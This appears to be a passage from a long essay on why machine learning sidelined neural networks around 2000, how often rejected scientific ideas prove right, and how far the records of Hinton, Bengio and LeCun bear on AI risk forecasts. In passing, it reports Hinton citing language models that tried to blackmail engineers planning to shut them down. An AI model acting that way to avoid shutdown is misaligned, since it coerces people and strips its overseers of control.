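From 2006, Hinton and others promoted unsupervised pre-training as a remedy for the problem of bad valleys. They first trained the network's layers one at a time on unlabelled examples, so that each layer learned a useful description of its input from the layer below. Ordinary training with labels then started from these weights instead of random ones. Many people took this to be the breakthrough that made deep networks possible.

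The MNIST results give a rough idea of how much pre-training helped. Among networks trained only on the original images, LeCun and colleagues list one from 2007 that made 89 errors with random, untrained connections in its feature-detecting layers. A similar network whose layers had first learned from unlabelled images made 62, a large improvement. But when researchers added elastic distortions to produce far more training images, a pre-trained network from 2006 made 39 errors, while one that Simard and colleagues had trained three years earlier without pre-training made about 40. In 2010 a network built by a group led by Dan Cireşan made 35 errors without pre-training or convolution, using six layers of ordinary connections, distorted images and a graphics processor.

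Pre-training seems to have been mainly a substitute for labelled data. ImageNet supplied plenty of labelled photographs, and the network that won its 2012 competition was trained only on those, starting from random weights. Image recognition researchers then largely stopped pre-training their networks layer by layer. Language models such as GPT-3 later returned to learning from unlabelled data, but they train all their layers together.

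The believers of 2006 were right that deep networks would win, but partly wrong about why they had not won yet. Like the sceptics, they thought that a deep network trained from a random start would usually get stuck, and they proposed pre-training as the cure. Pre-training did help to revive interest in the subject, but for images, more data, faster machines and some smaller improvements in training turned out to be enough. This weakens the claim that the evidence was plain to see before 2012, because the best-known argument for deep networks in those years rested on a technique that image recognition turned out not to need.

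### Historians and a retrospective doubter

Mikel Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) argues that Minsky and Papert's 1969 book could not by itself have settled the earlier dispute over neural networks, because its proofs concerned only simple networks. In his account, the dispute ended because researchers came to read the proofs as ruling out the whole approach, at a time when that conclusion was useful to symbolic AI, which was still establishing itself. The usual story is that the book proved neural networks were a dead end and research stopped, but some work on them continued.

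In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), a column for Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh argues that AI as a whole kept growing through the 1970s, which popular histories describe as its first winter. Despite disappointments and hostile reports, the number of people working on AI went up.

Neither of them was writing about NIPS in 2000, and Olazaran's paper predates it, but their warning about sources still applies. A field's reputation can fall while its work continues, and the people who later tell the story usually have an interest in how sharp the fall appears. Liu looked for the cause of the second decline and found "no great mythology or drama" in it, because the researchers had quietly drifted away.

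Shalizi's *Neural Nets, Connectionism, Perceptrons, etc* (2001) is useful here because he added to these notes for more than twenty years and left the old entries standing. In the first entries, from about 2000, he was already interested in neural networks as a statistical method, but he doubted the claim that they were better models of the mind because they resembled brains. He compared it to calling cars better models of animals than bicycles are, because cars touch the ground in four places. Nothing that happened in 2012 refutes this, since a program can be excellent at recognising photographs and still be a poor model of a brain.

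Around 2016, he recalled the years when neural networks virtually disappeared from the NIPS proceedings. He felt "very retro" for including them in his 2008 data mining course, and he dropped them the next year. He doesn't mention any experiment or proof that persuaded him. He seems to have followed the field, as most teachers do, and teachers who do this present the field's prevailing opinion to students as if it were a research finding.

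In his later notes, in 2022, he complained that the new enthusiasts had forgotten old results and were crediting a 2013 paper with a 1980s method of representing words by their patterns of use. He admitted that this might be "sour grapes", since deep learning had taken over at about the time he got tenure. In 2023 he returned to the landscape with many valleys and wrote that it was surprising that simply going downhill works so well. He thought the problem might have some hidden structure, or this kind of search might be much easier than people had believed, in which case he would "eat some crow".

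More than ten years after ImageNet, a capable statistician who accepted that neural networks can be trained was still not sure why. This is good evidence that the old theoretical worry was reasonable, since the researchers who held it in 2000 had far less evidence that it didn't matter in practice.

### Three charges, three verdicts

Some sceptics thought that neural networks could not compete with other methods. That was false, and results on handwritten digits had already refuted it for handwriting when they said it. But many reviewers probably held a weaker belief, that kernel methods and probabilistic models were the better bet for the next few years, and this is not clearly false even now. A student who began a doctorate on SVMs in 2000 and finished in 2005 would have worked on a method that stayed roughly level with neural networks on the best-known shared test, had better theory, and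 wasted less of the student's time.

It was reasonable to prefer SVMs, but not to dismiss neural networks. By 2000, published work showed that neural networks matched SVMs on MNIST, that banks relied on them, and that oversized networks did better than theory predicted. Computers were also getting faster every year, as Moravec had pointed out in his forecast. But nobody had a measured curve showing how much a network would gain from more computation, like the one OpenAI later published for language models. Without one, a confident forecast that neural networks would dominate the field had little more support than a confident forecast that they had no future. Given this evidence, the reasonable course was to keep some researchers working on each approach.

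Reviewers who read a paper and thought its method unpromising may have been wrong, but they were not unfair to the author. Rejecting a paper because "we don't do neural nets", as Bengio remembers some reviewers doing, was unfair even if the preference behind it was sensible. This very probably happened to some people, though there is no good evidence of how often. The exclusion was never complete, since one of the pre-trained networks in the MNIST list comes from a paper at NIPS itself in 2006.

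The sceptics' defence that they had little evidence is weaker to the extent that their own unfairness kept it scarce, since a field that frightens students away from a subject will get fewer experiments on it. It is uncertain how much this delayed neural networks. The labelled photographs and cheap graphics processors that proved decisive in 2012 did not depend on the reviewers at NIPS, so a more welcoming conference might have gained the field a few years, but hardly the whole period since Norvig's experiment.

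The argument's third premise, that the mistake came from something lasting in the way the field judges ideas, therefore has much less support than the usual account suggests. Missing evidence explains most of the preference for SVMs. But the habit of sorting papers and job candidates by the name of their method could easily recur, because hurried reviewers and hiring committees still need a quick way to sort. To use that habit as an argument against a consensus today, a critic would have to show that people are rejecting the work because of its label, not just that most experts disagree with it.

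## How often are rejected ideas right? The case for trusting the field anyway

Someone who thinks the researchers of 2000 had no excuse for misjudging neural networks can still trust expert consensus. A field dismisses many ideas, most of them wrong, and people forget the wrong ones. One famous mistake is therefore little evidence of how often dismissed ideas turn out to be right.

The astronomer Carl Sagan made this point with a joke in his book *Broca's Brain*. People laughed at Columbus, at the steamboat builder Robert Fulton and at the Wright brothers, he wrote, but "they also laughed at Bozo the clown" (as quoted in Today in Science History's *Bozo Quotes*). He was answering people who defend fringe beliefs by pointing to ridiculed geniuses, but he didn't want them silenced. In a longer extract on Quotewise, he first warns that suppressing sceptical discussion keeps the truth hidden.

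The joke works because people confuse the share of successful ideas that experts once dismissed with the share of dismissed ideas that later succeed. The first may be large while the second is tiny, just as every lottery winner bought a ticket but hardly any ticket buyers win. The story of neural networks' exclusion adds one example of a good idea that experts dismissed, but someone defending a dismissed idea today needs to know the base rate, which is the share of dismissed ideas that are good.

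Survivorship bias, which also affects the testimony about neural networks, makes rejected ideas seem right more often than they are. Anyone who estimates the rate from the cases that come to mind will count the ideas that succeeded and miss most of the ones that failed.

### Ten ridiculed geniuses

For years, a list has circulated online of scientists whom colleagues supposedly ridiculed and who were later proved right. In 2017, in Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries, which are a fairly arbitrary sample because the list is roughly alphabetical. He looked at whether other scientists had really scorned each idea, for how long, and whether its author had been alone in supporting it.

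Two of the cases happened largely as described. For about thirty years, other scientists ignored Hans Alfvén's ideas about the role of plasma (electrically charged gas) in space. Geologists scorned J Harlen Bretz for decades for saying an enormous flood had shaped the landscape of eastern Washington, because they believed such changes happened slowly.

Alexander gave half a point each to Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, a pioneer of black hole theory, and Ernst Chladni, who studied meteorites. Arthur Eddington attacked Chandrasekhar's theory, but Niels Bohr and Wolfgang Pauli quietly supported Chandrasekhar, who had a long and distinguished career. Chladni's ideas were well regarded within about ten years.

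The other six entries failed the check. Svante Arrhenius's examiners doubted his thesis on charged atoms, but leading chemists competed to work with him, and one travelled to Uppsala to recruit him. Robert Bakker, who helped persuade palaeontologists that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, had learned the idea from his professor at Yale. According to the list itself, nobody had ridiculed Crick and Watson. Alexander concluded that only a third of the ten fitted the pattern, and guessed that recognition took about ten years on average and very rarely as long as thirty.

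This was a quick check. For some entries Alexander relied on short online biographies, which may leave out old quarrels. The list's author also published a reply. The check can't show how often rejected ideas are right, because everyone on the list turned out to be right. But it gives some idea of how often stories about lone outcasts are accurate.

By Alexander's standard, neural networks would probably earn half a point. They were out of favour for about fifteen years, which is longer than his average. But their supporters were a small movement rather than a lone genius, and Hinton and Bengio had university posts and students during that time.

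Alexander used to share such lists. He changed his mind after several times thinking he had noticed something the experts had missed, then finding that many of them agreed with him. In 2009 he believed he was almost alone in worrying that many published findings fail when somebody repeats the experiment. He later saw a poll in *Nature* in which 90% of scientists called this a crisis and 3% said it wasn't one.

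Something similar happened with AI risk. People told Alexander and his friends that they were crackpots who should listen to real scientists, but when he looked into it, he found no consensus against them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom began writing extensively about AI risk in the early 2000s, and about ten years later the field had mostly accepted the idea. Alexander counts this in favour of experts, since a field that accepts such a strange-sounding theory within a decade can't be very closed-minded.

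His experience is a warning to anyone who claims to be fighting a consensus, because they may be fighting a journalist's account of it or an old version. But survivorship bias affects his examples too, because they are ideas that gained ground. If experts wrongly dismissed an idea and it never recovered, everyone thinks the experts were right.

### Laureates and their rejection letters

*Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) collects stories of resistance from people who later won Nobel Prizes in the sciences. It uses only documents in which the laureates were directly involved, such as autobiographies, interviews and Nobel lectures. In 19 cases other scientists were sceptical of the discovery, and in 24 cases the laureate met resistance from a journal's editors or referees.

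Some of these were plain misjudgements. In 1965 the *Journal of Chemical Physics* twice rejected the key paper behind Richard Ernst's prize because the editors thought it wasn't original enough. Others were hardly dismissals. When Hans Krebs sent *Nature* his first report on the citric acid cycle in 1937, the journal replied that it had enough letters to fill seven or eight weeks and offered to hold his until there was room. He sent it to another journal, which published it within two months. Referees rejected Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect because one of them had found mistakes in it.

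Baruch Blumberg's case is the most useful for thinking about base rates. He had linked a substance in the blood, the Australia antigen, to the cause of viral hepatitis. Referees rejected one of his papers because he was proposing another "candidate virus" when others had already announced many. Blumberg was right and shared a Nobel Prize in 1976, but the referees' doubt was sensible, because a reviewer who doubted every announced cause of hepatitis would have been right about most of them.

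Mario Capecchi's story can be used to argue for or against trusting a field's judgment. In 1980 he asked the National Institutes of Health to fund an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, and its reviewers refused because they thought success vanishingly unlikely. By 1984 he had good evidence that it was possible and applied again, and their new report began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The reviewers changed their minds as soon as they had evidence, but they had it only because Capecchi ignored them.

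Campanario warns that he did not gather his cases systematically and that nobody can generalise from them even to other laureates. They have the same weakness as the online list, because he started with people who had won. For each researcher like Blumberg, there may have been five or fifty others whose candidate virus was wrong, and we can't tell how many from laureates' memories.

### What becomes of rejected papers

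To get closer to the base rate, researchers have to follow every submitted manuscript, including the rejected ones. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) did this for 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) and *The Lancet*. The three journals rejected 946 of the manuscripts, and other journals later published 757 of those, according to a Phys.org report, *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014). Siler and colleagues then counted how often other articles cited each one.

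On the whole, the journals had judged well. Manuscripts that reviewers scored lower later received fewer citations, whether the journals had accepted or rejected them. Manuscripts that editors rejected without consulting reviewers (desk rejection) received fewer citations than those that reached a reviewer. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited articles, roughly the top 2%, and had desk-rejected 12 of them.

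The journals accepted so few manuscripts that chance could easily explain why they rejected all 14 of the most popular articles. If they had picked their 62 acceptances at random from the roughly 800 manuscripts that eventually appeared somewhere, they would have accepted about one of the 14 on average, and none about a third of the time. So the journals showed no skill at spotting the most popular articles, but there is also little sign that they were hostile to them.

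An editor can also desk-reject a paper without thinking it wrong. In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014) distinguishes checking whether researchers did their work properly from choosing what will interest a journal's readers. She writes that the *BMJ* looks for studies that may affect clinical practice, not ones that will collect citations. Bloom is the *BMJ*'s executive editor and had reason to defend the journal, but her distinction also applies to neural networks. If a reviewer rejected a paper because "we don't do neural nets", as Bengio remembers, that was a judgement about interest and is weak evidence that the idea was false.

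A much larger study is more favourable to journals. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, sent questionnaires to more than 52,000 authors who had published in 146 ecology journals, asking where they had submitted their articles before publication. They got usable histories of 10,580 manuscripts. The average journal was 23% as likely to desk-reject a manuscript that went on to be highly cited (in the top tenth) as an ordinary one, and 41% as likely to reject it after review.

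Paine and Fox also looked for mistaken rejections by following rejected manuscripts that were later sent to less prominent journals. Only 3.8% of these received more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. This figure probably understates how often the journals were wrong, because researchers tend to cite articles in prominent journals more. Paine and Fox were also both editors at one of the journals they studied.

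The questionnaire went only to people who had eventually published, so papers that never appeared are missing. Paine and Fox point out that if those were the worst papers, journals are even better judges than the study suggests. But any good paper whose author gave up would also be missing.

Machine learning reviewers seem less reliable. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited the 2014 NeurIPS conference, where they had sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Each committee chose only about half of the papers that the other chose. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports much the same result from a repeat in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 papers rejected in 2014. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations among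 accepted papers and a weak one among rejected papers, and the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at identifying the best. But this inconsistency can't explain why a whole subject fell out of favour, since random decisions would have accepted neural network papers as often as any others.

Citation counts are also a less reliable check on reviewers when a whole field shares a preference, because the people who cite papers belong to the same field as the people who review them. If most of them think an approach is unpromising, its papers will collect few citations and rejecting them will seem correct. Someone who checked in 2008 on the neural network papers that NIPS rejected in 2000 might well have concluded that the reviewers had done a good job.

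### Counting ideas instead of papers

A calculation with invented numbers can show how much a field's dismissal should count against an idea. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 unorthodox ideas, of which 20 are sound. The field dismisses half of the sound ideas and 90% of the unsound ones.

| | Sound | Unsound | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 10 | 882 | 1.1% |
| Not dismissed | 10 | 98 | 9.3% |
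| All ideas | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |

In this example, the field dismissed 892 ideas, of which 10 were sound. Before we know the field's opinion, an idea has a 2% chance of being sound. The chance is about 1.1% if the field dismissed the idea and about 9.3% if it didn't. Dismissal is therefore evidence against an idea, even though the field dismisses half of the sound ones.

The reason is that the field dismisses a larger share of unsound ideas than of sound ones. As long as that is true, a dismissal counts against an idea, even if the field also dismisses many sound ones. In the example, the field is a little over half as likely to dismiss a sound idea as an unsound one. The ecology journals discriminated better than that, although Paine and Fox measured the popularity of papers, not the soundness of ideas.

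Suppose someone hears the exclusion story and decides that the field dismisses two thirds of sound ideas instead of half. That would be about 13 of the 20, and the chance that a dismissed idea is sound would rise from 1.1% to about 1.5%. This is a relative increase of a third, but it would hardly change anyone's mind about a particular idea. Even if the field dismissed all 20 sound ideas, only 20 of the 902 dismissed ideas, or about 2.2%, would be sound.

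Moving from one half to two thirds is also a large change to make because of a single case. Someone who at first considers every miss rate from 0% to 100% equally likely has an average estimate of one half, and should raise it to two thirds after learning that the field dismissed one sound idea picked at random. Someone who already knew of ten sound ideas, five of them dismissed, should move only from 50% to about 54% after learning of the same case. The chance that a dismissed idea is sound would then be about 1.2%.

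### Why fame weakens the example

Even that small update wrongly assumes that people picked neural networks at random from all sound ideas. People cite neural networks because experts dismissed them and they later succeeded. If experts had welcomed them from the start, people who wanted an example of a wrongly rejected idea would use Bretz's flood or Blumberg's virus instead.

Suppose two fields have 20 sound ideas each, and the careless field dismisses 10 of them while the careful field dismisses 2. A sound idea picked at random is five times as likely to have been dismissed in the careless field (50% against 10%), so finding that it was dismissed would be good evidence that the field is careless.

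But suppose someone searches all 20 ideas for one that was wrongly dismissed. They are almost certain to find one in the careless field, but they will also find one about 88% of the time in the careful field, because the field could have been wrong about any of the 20. Finding one is therefore only about 1.14 times as likely in the careless field, so it is almost no evidence of which field the person is looking at.

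Supporters of the exclusion story can fairly object that they took their example from AI, the field they are arguing about, and did not search all of science for it. AI has had only a few major approaches, so finding one that was wrongly dismissed is more informative. In a field with only two sound ideas, a search would find a dismissed one 75% of the time if the field were careless and 19% of the time if it were careful, so the story would be about four times as likely in the careless field.

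This is the best defence of the example. But the narrower comparison must also include the approaches that AI researchers dismissed and never later accepted. People who know how neural networks were excluded seldom know any of those approaches.

### Where the case for deference is weakest

Nobody has a full list of rejected research programmes. Journals can keep the papers they reject, but no one records when a programme ends because students choose other subjects and departments hire other people. The figure of 20 sound ideas in 1,000 is therefore a guess, and it affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. If 200 of the 1,000 ideas were sound and the field judged them as accurately as before, a dismissed idea would have a 12% chance of being sound, about eleven times the earlier figure.

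Even large records of submissions don't show how often rejected ideas are right. The University of Vermont describes an analysis of more than 110,000 papers submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. Editors at *Science* rejected about 80% of its submissions before peer review. Across the two journals, the acceptance rate was 11.6% for papers from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4% for papers from the least prestigious. The researchers could not assess the quality of the manuscripts, so they don't know how much of this gap comes from better work and how much from the authors' status. To the extent that a decision depended on status, it is weaker evidence about the idea.

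A field's dismissal of an idea can also mean either that experts refuted it or that they ignored it. In an earlier Slate Star Codex essay, *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*, Alexander observed that biologists have written whole books to refute creationism, whereas developmental psychologists mostly ignored Judith Rich Harris's claim that parenting matters less than people think. When he became interested in AI risk around 2007, people told him that no serious AI expert was worried. This was mostly true, but the experts were working on other things and hadn't studied the danger. Alexander admits that the distinction is an unreliable guide, because experts also ignore cranks who are too obscure to be worth refuting.

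Probability theory supports his distinction. If a field ignores sound and unsound ideas equally often, being ignored is no evidence either way, and an idea in the example keeps its original 2% chance. That chance should fall only if the field examined the idea before dismissing it. Minsky and Papert examined simple neural networks before they judged them, but Pascal Fua and, it seems, Shalizi later just followed the prevailing opinion. Counting Fua and Shalizi as two more experts who had judged against neural networks would make the consensus look better informed than it was.

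A young field may also have different numbers from medicine or ecology. Its researchers have less experience of which ideas fail, and a correct verdict can become wrong within a decade as computers change. Suppose 200 of 1,000 unorthodox ideas are sound, and the field dismisses half of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. A dismissed idea then has a 17% chance of being sound, compared with 24% for one that escapes dismissal. Dismissal still counts against an idea, but so little that almost any direct evidence would outweigh it. Whether machine learning in 2000 was closer to this example or the first is unknown, as it is for AI research today.

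The exclusion story does refute the claim that expert consensus never goes badly wrong. One counterexample is enough, however it was found. Some people argue as if the claim were true when they treat most experts' rejection of an idea as the end of the discussion. But careful defenders of deferring to experts don't rely on that claim. Alexander calls consensus the best tool available for finding the truth and also says it isn't perfect.

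Deference in this careful form sets a starting point that evidence about the idea itself can change. Suppose a dismissed idea from the first example, with odds of 10 to 882, produces a result 50 times as likely from a sound idea as from an unsound one. Its odds rise to 500 to 882, or a chance of about 36%. By 2000 neural networks had produced results of roughly this kind. They had matched the best rival method on a public test and were reading millions of cheques a day. Those results were a much better reason to take neural networks seriously than the fact that other experts had rejected them.

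## Does having been right or wrong before predict who is right now?

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun defended neural networks through the same unpopular years and later shared the Turing Award for their work on them. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could destroy humanity, while LeCun thinks this is very unlikely. Anyone who wants to trust the people the field once excluded still has to choose between them, and can't choose based on that history because all three share it.

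People also argue that a field which misjudged neural networks must be a poor judge of AI today. AI researchers' recorded forecasts are better evidence on that than anything that happened at NIPS, because some of them can now be checked.

### Where the three pioneers disagree

The dispute became public in the spring of 2023. LeCun wrote in April that an AI takeover was "very, very low-probability and preventable rather easily". After Hinton gave a talk at Cambridge, LeCun complained that Hinton had only been thinking about the subject for a couple of months. This was not quite fair, as a profile of Hinton in the *New Statesman* that June shows. Hinton had already told the *New Yorker* in 2015 that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, but at that time he thought AI would not match the brain until at least 2070. When the interviewer asked why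 even that date hadn't alarmed him, he said things matter much more to people if they will happen in their children's lifetime.

Hinton told the magazine that the disagreement comes down to whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying, and that he thinks it does. LeCun thought something big was still missing, because babies and animals understand how the world works and AI systems don't. He also believed that a system has to act on the world to understand it. Hinton objected that astrophysicists can't act on black holes. LeCun has "no doubt" that superhuman AI will exist eventually, so they differ mainly about how soon it will come and how hard it will be to control.

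Two years later Hinton also cited the behavior of AI systems. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a summary of a public interview, he rejected LeCun's optimism partly because language models had already tried to blackmail engineers who were going to shut them down.

Bengio changed his mind the most. In a 2017 TED talk he asked his audience to set aside their fears, because machines were still very far from mastering the world as well as a two-year-old does. By June 2023 he had signed a call to stop developing the most powerful models for six months, and he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

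A two-to-one majority among three pioneers is weak evidence. Suppose each of them, judging independently, has a 60% chance of being right about the danger. A listener who starts at even odds and hears two say the danger is real and one say it isn't should end up at 60%, the same as if only one had spoken and said it was real. Hinton and Bengio are also close friends and colleagues, so their judgements are probably not independent, which would leave the listener below 60%.

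### What their persistence shows

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on an online forum, asks how much weight the three pioneers' views deserve. The essayist had a friend who doubted the arguments about AI risk until he heard Hinton make them, and wonders whether the friend should have changed his mind so much because of one expert.

The essayist sees two reasons to listen to the pioneers. One is that each has worked on deep learning for 30 or 40 years, though this only puts them level with other experts on the subject, and behind the people who build the newest models. The better reason is that they were among the few AI researchers whose approach worked, and they kept to it when it had produced little. By the same logic, the essayist gives less weight to Judea Pearl, who is worried about AI risk, and Melanie Mitchell, who is not, because the methods they worked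 on never came near the abilities of deep learning. This reasoning holds only if people who choose good methods are also good at judging danger. There is reason to doubt that, since Yudkowsky misjudged neural networks but may still be right about the risk.

The pioneers backed neural networks because brains are networks of neurons, but the essayist thinks the programs probably work because they can represent each thing as a very long list of numbers and so capture a great many of its features at once. Backpropagation, the method used to train them, has little in common with the way brains learn. If the pioneers were right for partly the wrong reason, their success is weaker evidence that their next intuition will be right.

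One reader objected that brains may get their abilities from the same kind of rich representation, and that if so, copying the brain was a sensible way to find it. The essayist answered that the pioneers hadn't worked out from first principles that networks would improve with more data and computation, but admitted that this was a high bar. The reader has the stronger argument. Someone who copies a bird's wing without understanding lift still has a good reason to copy it, because birds fly.

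A bigger difficulty is that Hinton reached his warning by giving up part of the belief that had made him famous. According to the New Statesman, he had long believed that a machine trained by backpropagation could not surpass a brain shaped by millions of years of evolution. The essayist adds that he began to worry about superintelligence while working on a more brain-like way to train networks, when he realised that backpropagation was going to be better. So for decades his faith in the brain led him to back the method that would win, but also to think there was no hurry to worry about the result. His change of mind may well be correct, but the people who trust him because of his record are relying on an intuition that he has partly abandoned.

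Hinton told Zhao (2025) that the press almost always misleads when it credits one person with a scientific advance, and that without him AI would have arrived a week or two later. He may be too modest, but if other people were about to do the same work, his success is weaker evidence of unusual foresight. Robert Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983 and missed the power of his approach. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (2026), Wright wonders whether Hinton saw it either.

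### Too late about intelligence, too early about radiologists

The pioneers also failed to foresee how fast AI would improve around 2020. The essayist counts this against them, but points out that almost nobody else foresaw it. AI has no experts on its future comparable to the physicists who worked out what an atomic bomb would do. The essayist therefore gives the three pioneers' views more weight than most other people's, but gives any individual expert's view less weight on this question than on most others.

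Hinton agrees that he was surprised. In 2023 he told Lazarus in a *Spectator* interview that until very recently the risks had looked "a long way off". At the end of 2025 he told Zhao that AI was advancing faster than he had anticipated. By then he had already moved his predictions to earlier dates once.

His best-known forecast was wrong in the other direction. In autumn 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten.

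Hospitals still relied on radiologists when the five years were up. In 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton's defence is reasonable for the technical half of the forecast, but he also gave bad career advice. A student who followed it would have turned down a profession that was about to grow. Hinton knew a great deal about what a network could do with an image, but less about the rest of a radiologist's work and how many more scans hospitals would order.

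This matters for Hinton's warning about extinction, which also depends on much more than a network's abilities, such as how companies use it and how governments respond. His radiology forecast is therefore a closer comparison than his success with neural networks. But it is only one forecast, and it doesn't show that he exaggerates in general. His date for AI changing radiology was too early, and his date for it matching the brain was too late. Because he has erred in both directions, a listener can't correct his dates by moving them all earlier or later, and his errors suggest only that the dates deserve wide margins.

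### Huang and Hinton argue about predictions

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, used Hinton's record against him on Ezra Klein's podcast. Klein had asked about Hinton's estimate that there is at least a 10% chance that AI will destroy society. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang replied that the number had no basis in science or research, and that "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He called the record of people who predict doom "literally horrible". According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, he also said that he was very fond of Hinton but hated his predictions, and that all of them had proved wrong.

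Dina (2026) notes in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang's example was Hinton's failed forecast about radiologists. A single forecast, whether a failure or a famous success, is not a track record. The claim that all of Hinton's predictions failed is also plainly false. He predicted that neural networks would learn to do remarkable things, and Nvidia is worth so much today largely because they did.

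Even Huang's account of radiology supports Hinton more than Huang intended. Xataka's *No sé mi dirección y no me importa* reports his argument that AI has already automated the study of scans, but that hospitals can now treat more patients and so need more radiologists. Huang offered this as an example, not a study's finding, and his claim about automation is open to doubt. But if Huang is right, Hinton's forecast about images came true within its ten-year limit, and only his forecast about jobs failed.

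Hinton answered in the *Guardian* in October that he was not predicting a particular event, only conveying a serious possibility of one. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes his comparison with a bus that has a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. Fakti.bg's *Geoffrey Hinton* likewise describes the figure as a way to show the scale of the risk.

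He is right that a 10% chance isn't a prediction that something will happen. If the bus arrives safely, the warning may still have been correct. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 10% chance of happening in some period, another gives it no chance, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the period passes without a disaster, the listener should raise the second person's chance of being right from 50% to only about 53%. We can therefore learn very little from events so far about which of them is right.

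But this also means Hinton can't get any credit for his number, and he has never claimed much for it. According to Scribner, he told CNN in August that such estimates amount to a "wild guess". In an earlier interview reported by Fortune, he said the chance of AI taking control was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and that nearly all experts could agree on that. He then put it at 10% to 20%.

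The event being forecast also varies. In the interview reported by Fortune, it was AI taking over, with no date. According to Digital Watch, the July 2025 forecast was a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. Fortune (2026) reported a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years, and Scribner described the same range as the chance that society collapses. Some of this variation is probably due to loose reporting. But AI could take over without killing everyone, and society could collapse without humanity dying out, so nobody could score these as one forecast.

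Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports that Huang has insisted there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030. This conflicts with Hinton's view less than it seems to, because if a 15% risk were spread evenly over 30 years, only about 2 percentage points would fall in the first four. Huang may be right about 2030 without giving any reason to be calm about 2050. Hinton told CNN that Huang's confidence was misplaced, because nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed before. The same objection applies to Hinton's own figure, but he presents it as a guess.

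Hinton also told NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* that Huang has a large financial interest in not slowing AI down, because he wants to sell more chips. That is a good reason to check Huang's claims about risk, but it doesn't make his point about radiologists less true.

### How well does the field forecast AI?

Even if the experts of 2000 were poor judges of AI, today's experts may be better or worse. Many people who now publish at the main conferences were still at school in 2000. We can find out how well today's experts judge AI by looking at their own forecasts.

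The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming competition problems. The median expert forecast that the best score on its hard problems in 2026 would be 14%. An AI system had scored 33% before the year was over. The 2021 forecasts for the MATH test were also too low. These are only two tests, and a fair assessment would score every question the experts answered, including any on which they expected too much. Still, both misses were large, and both forecasts were recorded before the results.

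AI Impacts has asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, their combined answers gave an even chance of this by 2061. In 2022, after six years of fast progress, the date was only one year earlier, 2060. In the 2023 survey it was 2047, 13 years earlier than the year before.

Forecasts should change in response to news, and ChatGPT appeared between the last two of those surveys. But when AI Impacts asked the same researchers in 2023 when machines would be able to take over every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2116, which is 69 years later than their date for every task. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job. Respondents whose answers to nearly the same question differ by 69 years can't have a reliable date in mind, so a critic is entitled to give their dates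 little weight.

The critic can argue that researchers underestimate AI without citing the exclusion of neural networks. These results also count against the usual explanation for that exclusion, which is prejudice. Most of the researchers who now underestimate AI work with neural networks or alongside people who do, so prejudice against neural networks can't be what makes them too cautious. A technology that improves this fast may be hard to forecast, for its supporters as well as its critics.

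### Why low forecasts of ability don't settle the danger

Experts who keep underestimating what AI can do aren't necessarily underestimating the danger, though AI risk advocates sometimes argue that they must be. An expert's estimate of the danger depends at least on how likely they think very capable AI is by some date and how likely they think a disaster is once it exists.

Suppose one researcher thinks very capable AI has a 50% chance of being built by 2050, and that disaster has a 4% chance of following if it is. Her overall estimate of disaster is 2%. A colleague agrees about the 50% but puts the chance of disaster at 40% if such AI is built, so his overall estimate is 20%. Both then learn that very capable AI is practically certain by 2050, which raises her estimate to 4% and his to 40%. Both should be more worried than before, but his estimate is still ten times hers. Because they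 made the same mistake about timing, we can't use it to tell which of them is right about how likely disaster is once such AI exists.

The AI Impacts surveys suggest that researchers treat the timing of advanced AI and its danger as separate questions. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The median estimate of the chance of a permanent disaster did not change, though it rose in the next survey.

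Perhaps the researchers were too slow to connect when AI will arrive with how dangerous it will be. If AI arrives sooner, people have less time to learn how to control it, so the chance of disaster once it exists may go up. An expert who felt safe only because the danger seemed 50 years away should reconsider. But more capable AI could help people find security flaws or monitor other AI systems, which would lower the risk. Someone who wants to show that experts underestimate the danger has to address these effects directly.

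### What would make a track record informative

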